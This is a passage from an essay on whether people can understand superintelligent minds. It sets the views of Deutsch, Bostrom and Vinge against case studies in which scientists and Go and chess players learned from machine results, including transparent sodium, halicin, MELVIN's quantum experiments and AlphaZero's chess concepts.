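Critics also doubt that people could tell if their own thinking fell short of universality. A system of numerals that can write every whole number seems complete to someone who only counts sheep, but it cannot write one half. Deutsch could fairly answer that people noticed this gap and invented fractions without new brains. That is good evidence about the gaps people have filled, but weaker evidence about any they have never noticed.

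### Differences between people

Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences among humans. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that they lack knowledge and a reason to acquire it, and that defective hardware cannot be the cause in so many people. An acquaintance of his says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, whereas members of Deutsch's family who had to emigrate learned new languages quickly. Deutsch thinks that someone from a culture without formal logic could also learn to follow quantum computing, though they would have to learn much more than a language.

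Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike, perhaps when the twins are around four. That is possible, but this kind of defence makes his position very hard to test, because he can blame any failure to learn on motive, upbringing or culture.

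Finney's Mensa puzzles would be a fairer test, since people couldn't blame failure on a lack of time. But they test whether people can find an answer, while Deutsch's argument requires only that people could understand one. Physics students learn general relativity every year, though hardly any of them would have discovered it.

Another difficulty is where universality begins. If it is all or nothing, there must be a line between an ape and Einstein. Deutsch puts everyone without serious brain damage above that line. If ability instead rises by degrees, as tests of people seem to suggest, it's hard to see why it should stop rising at the cleverest human.

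### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out a more careful scheme. He describes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter.

Besides speed and quality superintelligence, there is collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds and works best on tasks they can divide among themselves. The guide uses looking up a fact on the internet as an example of a task that is hard to divide. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Sullivan had already argued in 1998 that companies are collective superintelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747.

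A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster at the things they can do. Bostrom explains this by comparing humans with other animals, and most people with those who lack a particular mental ability. His claim is weaker than Rees's because it concerns only what people can do in practice. A quality superintelligence could exist even if a person with unlimited time and patience could follow everything it did.

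Bostrom says the three forms differ in direct reach, the tasks each can carry out itself. Their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually build the others and have them do the work.

This distinction accommodates both sides of the 1997 exchange. If (H) is true, an ordinary person has enormous indirect reach, but Yudkowsky objects that their direct reach doesn't grow to match. Two people who know no mathematics may raise a mathematician, but that doesn't mean they can prove her theorems. The distinction also qualifies Deutsch's claim that technology can equalise speed and memory. A notebook or computer extends someone's direct reach when it helps them grasp an idea, but not when the computer has the idea and the person only owns the computer.

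### How much people might follow

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay and argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He noticed that his commentators mostly accepted that machines could reach human-level intelligence, but objected to his claim that people could not know what superhuman minds would be like. He still intuitively favoured that claim, but over the years he had found Hanson's more moderate view increasingly plausible.

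Vinge then described a creature that lies between the two sides. Its self-aware, decision-making part might be no deeper than a person. Beneath that, it would correlate vast amounts of information, and the results would reach the self-aware part as extraordinarily good intuition. People are already a little like this, since much of what they call creativity happens outside awareness. One could talk with such a creature easily without learning how it reached its conclusions, because it might not know itself.

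Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) also discussed the popular comparison between people and insects. Finney noted that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but correctly treats a person as a large animal to avoid. This crude model works for the few things the butterfly needs to predict. He thought people might likewise predict some of what greater minds do without understanding their thoughts. Vinge expected the gap to be more like the one between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He also doubted that someone who grew enough to cross it would still be the same person, since a child is much more than an enlarged embryo. If he is right, adding hardware until a person understands something would not always show that the original person could have understood it.

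### Whether "super" describes only the equipment

People still disagree about whether greater speed and scale would produce a different kind of thinking. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has suggested that future systems will think thoughts people could never conceive. In 2025, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was asked whether human intelligence is a natural ceiling and answered, "Absolutely not." He based this on physical differences between brains and computers. Neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at about 30 metres a second, compared with close to the speed of light for electronic signals. A brain uses 20 watts, while a data centre can use hundreds of megawatts.

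These figures are good evidence for speed superintelligence, but they do not by themselves support Hinton's claim, as sceptics have stressed. They argue that "super" describes the equipment rather than the intelligence, because better-equipped machines perform the same mental operations as people, only faster and on more material. In one detailed version of this view, a mind has exactly eight ways of dealing with scarce resources, missing information and conflicting demands, and a mind with all eight has nothing further to acquire. On the same view, an answer that a machine could not in principle explain to a patient person would be noise, not a superior solution.

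The wording is a useful warning against inferring "incomprehensible" from "faster", but the argument behind it is weak. Eight categories broad enough to cover all thought would also cover a toddler's, yet a toddler cannot follow a professor. The remark about noise is harder to accept. Thompson's endgame table wins with two bishops against a knight whether or not anyone can explain the moves. The sceptics could say that a table isn't intelligent, but then they can't dismiss a machine's answers just because nobody can explain them.

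A difference in quantity might also look like a difference in kind. People can keep only a few items in mind at once. A mind that could hold ten thousand might notice a pattern that a person working through the same items on paper would never see as a whole. Deutsch expects good notation and software to make up for this limit, as they often have. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, from 2025, would support Deutsch, while Gamburd's fear of unfathomable proofs, from 2026, suggests the opposite, but neither has been proved.

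### What each position predicts

If Minsky is right, programs that learn without human examples should keep arriving at ideas that people already have. They may also produce some unfamiliar ideas, but these should become common mainly in machines with so much memory that they no longer need to be economical.

Deutsch's view implies that people who study a machine's result for long enough will understand it in the ordinary way. If they fail, the explanation should be too long to follow in a human lifetime, or the machine should have no explanation either, as may be true of Wolfram's axiom. Failure should become more common as explanations get longer.

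Chomsky and McGinn would instead expect people to fail in particular subjects, even when the explanation is short and the teaching is good. If that happened often, the sceptics about "super" would have to give up their claim.

A machine would support Rees or strong superhumanity only if it had something people lack, in addition to an answer that baffles them. It might solve new problems of the same type with very little search, or pass a brief summary to a second machine that could then solve them too. If able people studied the same summary for years with good tools and still could not predict a single new case, that would be strong evidence for a difference in kind.

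Failure to explain a machine's result would not be conclusive, because the next person to try might succeed, and Jevons was wrong about his number. Success is also only limited evidence for Deutsch, who wrote in 2019 that existing programs do not think, and that chess engines had improved only because their designers kept narrowing what they could consider. So by his own account, people who explain the results of such programs have not yet tested his claim about AGI. Believers in strong superhumanity can also say that their claim is untested, since the machines people have managed to follow may not have been intelligent enough.

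## 2009–2025: Materials, molecules and experiments that scientists explained afterwards

If Deutsch is right, scientists who study a machine's result for long enough should come to understand it. Chemistry and physics offer a fair test, because a program that proposes a material, a drug or an experiment usually gives no reasons. Researchers check the proposal by making the thing and measuring it, and often ask why it works only afterwards. People can easily invent an explanation that fits one known result, so it matters whether they can use the explanation to predict new ones.

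### Sodium that turns transparent

A crystal repeats a small block of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. At low temperature, the stable crystal is the one with the lowest enthalpy, which is its energy plus pressure times volume. A computer can calculate the enthalpy of an arrangement fairly well from quantum mechanics, but the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of atoms in the cell. Chemists therefore used to try structures borrowed from similar materials, and missed those nobody had thought of.

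Oganov, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary crystal structure prediction and novel high-pressure phases*, describe a program called USPEX that searches by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. Make a first generation of crystals by placing atoms at random.
2. Adjust the atoms and the cell of each crystal until no small change lowers its enthalpy.
3. Discard the worst crystals and pick parents from the rest, favouring the best.
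4. Make new crystals by joining a slab of one parent to a slab of another, by swapping atoms of different elements, or by distorting the cell.
5. Add the new crystals to the best of the old ones and return to step 2.

The method works partly because atoms mostly affect their near neighbours, so a well-arranged slab usually stays well arranged in the offspring. Good structures also tend to resemble one another, which helps the search narrow towards them. In one test on a magnesium silicate with 40 atoms in its cell, USPEX found the known structure after adjusting between 600 and 950 candidates, while 120,000 random attempts failed to find it.

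In 2009 the group applied the program to sodium, a soft, shiny metal. Physicists expect almost any material to become metallic if they squeeze it hard enough. Some theorists had calculated that sodium might do the opposite because its atoms would pair up, but they had started from educated guesses about the structure. USPEX found a structure without pairs in which sodium would be a transparent insulator. *Transparent Dense Sodium* (Ma, Eremets and colleagues, 2009) then reports an experiment that squeezed real sodium between two diamonds. The sodium was still shiny at 120 gigapascals (GPa) but became transparent at about 200 GPa, nearly two million times atmospheric pressure.

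The experiment did not fully match the calculation, which had put the change at 260 GPa. Ma and colleagues blamed the difference mainly on their method's known tendency to favour metals. Their X-ray pattern was also too poor to determine the structure independently, although the lines they could see were in the predicted positions.

They explained the transparency in the same paper. At such pressures, the atoms are so close together that their inner electrons overlap and push the outer electrons into the gaps between the atoms. The outer electrons are trapped there, so they can't carry a current or absorb visible light. For every two atoms, one gap holds a pair of electrons. Chemists call such a solid an electride, because the trapped electrons take the place of negative ions.

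This account also explained the crystal's odd shape. Its atoms lie in layers like stacked spheres, which should make the cell 3.27 times as tall as it is wide, but the calculated ratio at 320 GPa is only 1.39. The trapped electrons occupy every other layer. If one treats the electron pairs as the spheres instead, the ideal ratio is 1.63, which is much closer. So the structure depends largely on how the electron pairs pack, and much less on how the atoms do.

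Gatti (2010), in *Sodium*, soon predicted from this structure that just above the transition the crystal should be transparent in one direction and reflective in another. That calculation took a computer, but a later model by Mao-sheng Miao and Roald Hoffmann, explained in *Crystal Chemistry at High Pressure* (2023), needs little more than a sketch. They treat each gap as an atom without a nucleus, with its own energy levels. At ordinary pressure these levels are higher than those of the real atoms, so the electrons stay on the atoms. Compression raises both, but it raises the atoms' levels faster because of repulsion from the inner electrons. Once the atoms' levels are higher than those of the gaps, the electrons move into the gaps.

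Some electrides exist at ordinary pressure, and researchers still disagree about why. Xiao, Bristowe and Mostofi (2026), in *Theory and Discovery of Electrides*, propose that the atoms around a gap share a bond at its centre. They calculated how far each element's atoms can be from the centre before electrons stop gathering there. The limit for calcium is 2.74 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the distance in a known electride made of calcium and nitrogen is 2.73. Anyone with the list of limits can therefore judge roughly, without a computer, whether a new crystal could be an electride.

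The limits do not show whether electrons actually occupy the gap. To find out, Xiao and colleagues had a computer examine 51,913 crystals from a database. Almost all the known electrides in the database scored highly, as did some compounds that nobody had classified as electrides, such as one of hafnium and gold. The researchers found no sharp line between electrides and other materials. So people can explain transparent sodium well and use the idea elsewhere, but they are still working out how far it extends.

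### Salt in the wrong proportions

Table salt contains one sodium atom for every chlorine atom, because sodium readily gives up one electron and chlorine takes one. In *Unexpected stable stoichiometries of sodium chlorides* (2013), Zhang, Oganov and colleagues used USPEX to vary these proportions as well as the structure. The program predicted that five other compounds would be stable under pressure, including NaCl₃ from 20 GPa and Na₃Cl from 77 GPa. The team then made both in the laboratory.

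Earlier experimenters had compressed salt to 304 GPa without seeing either compound. Salt does not decompose on its own, even at these pressures, so to make the compounds experimenters have to add extra chlorine or sodium and heat the mixture with a laser. Nobody had a good reason to try this until the calculation predicted the compounds. Such calculations do not always lead to a discovery. In 2009 theorists predicted similarly strange compounds of lithium and hydrogen, but experimenters had not managed to make them by 2013.

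The explanation used mostly familiar chemistry. Below 48 GPa, NaCl₃ contains groups of three chlorine atoms in an almost straight line, and each group shares roughly one extra electron. Chemists already knew of similar groups of three iodine atoms. Zhang and colleagues also explained why the atoms come in threes. In a row of chlorine atoms by itself, the outermost energy band is half full of electrons, which makes the row break into pairs. Electrons from sodium fill the band to two thirds, which makes the row break into threes. Na₃Cl, by contrast, consists of layers of ordinary salt alternating with layers of metallic sodium.

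So Zhang and colleagues did not need electrons trapped in gaps to explain the new salts, although the same program had found both the salts and transparent sodium. They expected surprises in other simple systems too, such as potassium and chlorine. Chemists could use this to decide where to look, but they would have had to run the search again to learn which formulas would be stable.

In both cases, the program found structures that no one had imagined, but it calculated their energies with quantum mechanics that people had worked out decades earlier. Researchers therefore had reason to expect that ordinary concepts would explain the results. Neural networks such as GNoME and MatterGen, which later proposed materials in large numbers, learned from data.

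### What failed experiments taught

Chemists can often calculate whether a crystal would be stable, but they can rarely predict whether a particular mixture in a sealed vessel will produce it. A team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania had this problem with crystals that combine vanadium, selenium and oxygen with amines, which are organic molecules containing nitrogen. The team worked mostly by trial and error, and its old notebooks recorded many failed experiments of the kind journals seldom publish.

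The team typed these up and trained a model on nearly 4,000 experiments, according to Physics Today's *machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments*. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes how the researchers assigned nearly 300 properties to each reaction, making it a point in a space with that many dimensions. A program called a support vector machine then looked for a boundary separating the successes from the failures. The program predicts whether a new recipe will succeed by checking which side of the boundary it falls on.

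In 2016 the team reported a test with 34 amines that nobody had tried in such reactions. The model suggested nearly 500 reactions, of which 89 per cent produced crystals. Experienced chemists succeeded with 78 per cent of their own choices, so the model's suggestions failed half as often. ChemistryViews reports that the model's success did not depend on how closely a new amine resembled the known ones, so it was probably doing more than copying the recipe for the most similar amine.

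Nobody can picture a boundary in 300 dimensions, so the researchers drew a decision tree from the model. A decision tree is a flowchart that reaches a prediction through a series of simple questions, and a chemist can read a branch as a hypothesis. One hypothesis was that long amines with three or four nitrogen atoms need oxalate, a small carbon compound, in the mixture. The team also published the structure of a crystal that contains both.

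A tree like this describes the model, which might have learned the laboratory's habits as well as the chemistry. For example, someone who always used oxalate with long amines might also have been unusually careful. Only new experiments can show whether this happened. The 89 per cent figure is for the full model, and a chemist using only the tree might do worse. Still, people can state the tree's branches briefly, teach them and test them without the model. Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the team put its database online and hoped other chemists would add their own failed experiments.

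### A formula chosen from three billion

Perovskites are a large family of crystals with the formula ABX₃. Engineers use several of them in solar cells and catalysts. Each B ion sits at the centre of six X ions, which form an octahedron. The octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ions fill the spaces between them. Not every combination of A, B and X forms this structure, and chemists want to predict which ones will.

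For more than 90 years they have used a rule by Victor Goldschmidt. If a, b and x are the radii of the three ions, his tolerance factor is

t = (a + x) / (√2 × (b + x)).

Goldschmidt's tolerance factor equals 1 when the ions, pictured as hard balls, fit together exactly. Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, tested it on 576 compounds that chemists had already studied. Even with the best limits, 0.825 and 1.059, it correctly predicted whether a compound forms a perovskite for only 74 per cent of them. For iodides it was right 33 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

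Bartel and colleagues had a program look for a better formula. They gave it the charges of the ions, their radii and the ratios of the radii, and it combined these over and over by mathematical operations until it had about three billion candidates. It then ranked the candidates by how well each one separated perovskites from other compounds in a training set of 460. A second, slower test of the best 100,000 picked out the winner, which had been only 14,467th in the first ranking:

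τ = x/b − n × (n − (a/b) / ln(a/b)).

Here n is the charge of the A ion, and ln is the natural logarithm. A value below 4.18 means the compound should be a perovskite. This cut-off is the only number the program adjusted to fit the data.

Strontium titanate, SrTiO₃, is a well-known perovskite. The standard radii are 1.44 ångströms for strontium, 0.605 for titanium and 1.40 for oxygen, and strontium has a charge of 2. So x/b is 2.314, a/b is 2.380, and dividing 2.380 by its logarithm gives 2.745. Then

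τ = 2.314 − 2 × (2 − 2.745) = 3.80,

which is below the cut-off. Goldschmidt's t is 1.00, so the old rule gets this one right too. But t is also 1.00 for NaBeCl₃, which is not a perovskite. With radii of 1.39, 0.45 and 1.81 and a charge of 1, the new formula gives

τ = 4.022 − 1 × (1 − 2.739) = 5.76,

which is well above 4.18.

The first term accounts for most of the difference. It is large for NaBeCl₃ because beryllium is too small to keep six chlorine ions apart. The part with the logarithm becomes very large when A and B are nearly the same size. Other structures, which give both ions similar surroundings, are then more stable. Bartel and colleagues admit that the role of n is less clear. They interpreted these terms after the program had chosen them and did not derive the logarithm from the forces between ions.

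The new rule was right for 92 per cent of the 576 compounds, including 94 per cent of the 116 that were not used to find the rule. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the new rule wrongly accepted 11 per cent of the compounds that are not perovskites, compared with 51 per cent for the old one. Goldschmidt's geometry shows only whether the ions could fit into the structure, whereas the program searched for a rule that separated the compounds that form it from those that do not.

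The formula also carried over to double perovskites, in which two different ions share the B positions. Bartel and colleagues used the average of the two ions' radii, and the formula was right for 91 per cent of 918 known compounds. They then listed 23,314 unknown compounds that it predicts to be stable. A student with a table of radii and a calculator can make the same predictions. Other researchers had already trained more complicated models that were also accurate, but those models did not produce a readable formula.

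Chemists still use Goldschmidt's rule. *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026), a review of perovskites that contain lead, uses it to discuss trends but warns that it is "not a law". Perhaps chemists keep it because they understand where it comes from. The new formula is just as easy to use and gives better results, but they understand less about why it has the form it does.

### Halicin

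In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an antibiotic that a neural network had helped them find. They had first measured whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the gut bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained the network on the results. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026) identifies the network as a message-passing network, a type that represents a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as lines joining them. It repeatedly updates the numbers attached to each part of the molecule using those of neighbouring parts, then combines them into a single score, here an estimate of the chance that the molecule stops the bacteria from growing.

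Stokes and colleagues ran the network on collections of molecules that were new to it. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, they chose which molecules to test by score, chemical structure and availability. One was a known inhibitor of a human enzyme, and its structure was unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. They renamed it halicin, after HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It killed many kinds of bacteria and cured infections in mice. A further search of 107 million molecules led to eight more antibacterial compounds.

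Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher gave halicin a prominent place in *The Age of AI* (2021). They wrote that people could not say precisely why the drug worked, and argued that the AI had detected "aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect". Their earlier Atlantic article, *The Metamorphosis*, took a similar view of the chess program AlphaZero and compared AI to the oracle of Delphi, which left people to interpret its sayings.

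Their argument runs together two questions: why halicin kills bacteria, and why the network gave it a high score.

Stokes and colleagues had largely answered the question about the bacteria by the time the book came out. A bacterium pumps hydrogen ions out through its membrane, which leaves the outside more acidic than the inside, and uses their flow back in to make fuel. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains that halicin removes this difference in acidity. If so, the drug's strength should depend on the acidity of its surroundings, and the researchers found that it became weaker as they made the surroundings less acidic.

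The explanation also partly accounts for later findings. *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans* (2024) notes that halicin stops strains of *E. coli* with genes for resistance to various other antibiotics, as one would expect if those genes defend against different kinds of attack. But halicin works poorly against resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which also needs its hydrogen ions. Nobody could have predicted this exception from the mechanism alone, so people understand how the drug acts better than where it will fail.

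The network's score is harder to explain, because nobody could read a chemical reason from the original network's weights. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher have a point there, and nobody had noticed the drug's power against bacteria before. But "perhaps cannot detect" is less convincing. The network learned from people's laboratory measurements, and anyone who had added halicin to a dish of *E. coli* would have seen the result. People had not looked because there were too many molecules to try.

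Marc Rotenberg, who works on AI policy, criticised the book in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) for encouraging people to accept a machine's conclusions without explanation. He quotes the book's prediction that people will "remain unaware of what [the machine] is learning". That prediction began to look wrong for antibiotics within about two years. In December 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on halicin, published a study using networks trained on about 39,000 compounds. A second program searched each high-scoring molecule for a small part that would score highly by itself. Chemists could then look for other molecules with the same part. The team used this method to find a new class of antibiotics, which worked against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus* in mice.

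This kind of explanation shows a chemist which part of the molecule the network relied on. Laboratory work is still needed to find out why that part harms bacteria. But people can use the explanation to predict which untested molecules are worth trying, and test those predictions by experiment.

### Experiments that a program designed

When two photons, or particles of light, are entangled, measurements on them agree in ways that no description of each photon on its own can explain. In the simplest case, each photon has one of two values. Physicists also want to entangle more than two photons, and to entangle photons in more dimensions, which means with more possible values. They do this by sending light through crystals, mirrors and other parts. Mario Krenn, who later helped to write the criteria for scientific understanding, found it hard to work out by intuition how to arrange these parts.

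*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) presents MELVIN, a program that he and his colleagues wrote. It arranges parts at random, calculates the quantum state they would produce and compares it with the one the physicists want. If the state is wrong, as it usually is, the program starts again. It also saves useful groups of parts and treats each as a single new part, so that it can build more complicated experiments later, which resembles the use of lemmas in a proof. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) still describes MELVIN as heavily based on random search.

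In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn recalls giving the program two sources of photon pairs, each of which produced entanglement in three dimensions. He had thought it impossible to get more than 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions by reshuffling them, but the program found a design that did.

He had assumed that each source would produce one pair. In MELVIN's design, both pairs could come from the same source, and photons from either source travelled along the same paths, so the outcome didn't show which source had produced them. In quantum mechanics, possibilities that nobody could tell apart even in principle combine into a single state, and this created the extra entanglement. Leonard Mandel and colleagues had used the same effect in a 1991 experiment, but nobody had connected it with producing entanglement of this kind.

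Once they had the principle, Krenn and colleagues could design experiments with a pencil. Draw a point for each photon path, and a line between two points for each crystal that can send one photon into each of those paths. Take four points, A, B, C and D, and suppose that exactly one photon arrives at the end of each path. Two crystals must have fired, and between them their lines must touch every point once. There are only three ways to do this:

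- AB and CD
- AC and BD
- AD and BC

The crystals can be chosen so that the first way gives every photon the value 0, the second gives 1, and the third gives 2. Since nothing reveals which crystals produced the photons, the result is a combination of all three possibilities, in which the four photons are entangled in three dimensions.

Mathematicians had long studied such pairings, so the physicists could use their results. The mathematician Ilya Bogdanov proved that the same method cannot entangle six photons in three dimensions. With six or more points, a third complete pairing always creates further, mixed ones, which spoil the state. Physicists would need additional equipment, or possibilities that cancel each other out. Even years of failed searches by MELVIN would not have proved that no such experiment existed.

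This is one of the clearest cases of people understanding a machine's result. They can state the principle in a sentence, teach it with a drawing and use it to find out what is impossible. They also built it into MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, which improves these drawings by gradual adjustment rather than relying on random trials. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) says people could learn so much from MELVIN partly because it combines separate, recognisable parts, so physicists can often interpret its designs.

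Krenn and colleagues later applied gradual adjustment to a much larger problem. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space, which detectors measure by comparing laser beams that have travelled along arms several kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2025, presents 50 designs that, according to simulations, should be more sensitive than the next generation of detectors that people had planned. None of the 50 has been built yet, so they have passed a weaker test than sodium or halicin.

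The first designs were so tangled that Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists, said people could not comprehend them. The team removed the parts that made no difference and tried to connect the rest with known effects. They took months to work out one design, which sends light around an additional ring several kilometres long before measuring it. The design used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier. As with Mandel's experiment, the explanation was old physics that nobody had thought to use in this way.

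The researchers report that such simplification also led to some new ideas, but they do not claim that physicists have explained all 50 designs. They published all 50 as a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo", hoping that others would find more ideas in them. A physicist can check any design by rerunning the simulation, but might need months to find out why the design works.

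## 2016–2026: What players learned from Go and chess programs

Board games are a stricter test of what people have learned from a machine, because professionals can't rely on memorised moves for long. They meet new positions in almost every game and must play them without the program's help.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

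### How the programs choose a move

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, both from Google DeepMind, combine neural networks with a search. For any position, the networks give each legal move a probability, which serves as a proposal, and estimate who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, starting again from the current position on each pass. At every branching, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of roughly

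average estimate + c × probability × √N / (1 + n).

The average covers the positions the search has already reached through that move. N is the number of earlier passes through the branching point, n is the number of those passes that took this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 passes. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average estimate of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.57. Move B has a probability of 0.02, and its single visit gave an estimate of 0.55. Its value is 0.55 + 0.02 × 10/2, or 0.65, so the next pass explores B. B gets more visits if its continuations look good, but if they look bad, its average falls and the search returns to A. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits, which can be one to which the network gave a very low probability.

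AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, started with only the rules. After games against themselves, they adjust their neural network so that its proposed moves better match the search's choices and its estimates of who will win better match the actual results. Gobet and Sala (2019) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that one version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 and lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the usual rating formula, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

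### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid such moves early in the game because the opponent could respond by building secure territory along the fourth line. Li (2026) recounts in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that experts first dismissed the move as a mistake and later saw it as the turning point. The move gave up territory at the edge for influence over the centre, a trade that turned out to be better than players had thought.

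Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37, from the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, at 1 in 10,000. This figure measures how unusual the move was among human games, not how hard it is to understand. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had considered about equally unlikely, and he won that game.

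### What changed in professional Go

After his defeat in 2017, Ke Jie said that computers had shown people to be "completely wrong" about Go. If so, professionals had a lot to learn. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a freely available program similar to AlphaZero, choose its own move in every position, and defined the quality of the human move as

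100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began playing new sequences earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before the programs arrived, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points. Players had become much better at judging which new moves were worth playing.

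Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 the sequence of play was new in 99 per cent of games. Players also answered better right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have been no use.

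The study's timing alone cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reviews two other studies that provide better evidence. One found that the quality of play began to rise when a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The other found that players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside did. So players seem to have gained less from watching AlphaGo win than from trying moves on a program at home and seeing its replies and evaluations.

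Donald Michie wanted machines to express in symbols what they had learned. Go programs do not do this, yet professionals got better at new positions, even when playing without a program's help. That is one sign of understanding, though better play does not show that the players could explain their moves. The measure is also somewhat circular because it relies on KataGo's evaluations, and players who train with similar programs may pick up KataGo's mistakes as well as its strengths.

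### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess supports Minsky's prediction that a mind learning by itself would arrive at many of the ideas people already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network, although it was trained without human games. Most of these concepts became readable at about the same stage of training, when the network's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

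Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that people lack. Their journal version (2025) describes the method. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers (16,384 in one of the layers they used). They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. A position's score for that concept is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

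The researchers worked out the weights from AlphaZero's search, which chooses some lines of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, positions along the chosen line should score higher for it than those along the rejected lines, or lower if the aim is to prevent something. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would fit, because they give 5 for the first line and 3 for the second. The weights 0, 0 and −1 would fit too, so the researchers would need further comparisons to choose between them. From the weights that met all the conditions, they took those with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This makes most of the weights zero, which keeps the concept as simple as possible.

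The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero had therefore probably learned the concepts they found late in its training. They then filtered these concepts in two ways.

- **Can another program learn it?** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They then checked that it had learned more than it would have from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the concepts that remained, 50 rounds of training on a few examples could replace at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training.
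- **Is it new to people?** The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. A concept passed if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number taken from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

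The second filter is only a rough guide to novelty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept that is rare in human games might still combine ideas that every strong player knows.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who have all held a world title then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first attempted four puzzles per concept unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no verbal explanation and no labels grouping the puzzles by concept. Finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

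| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

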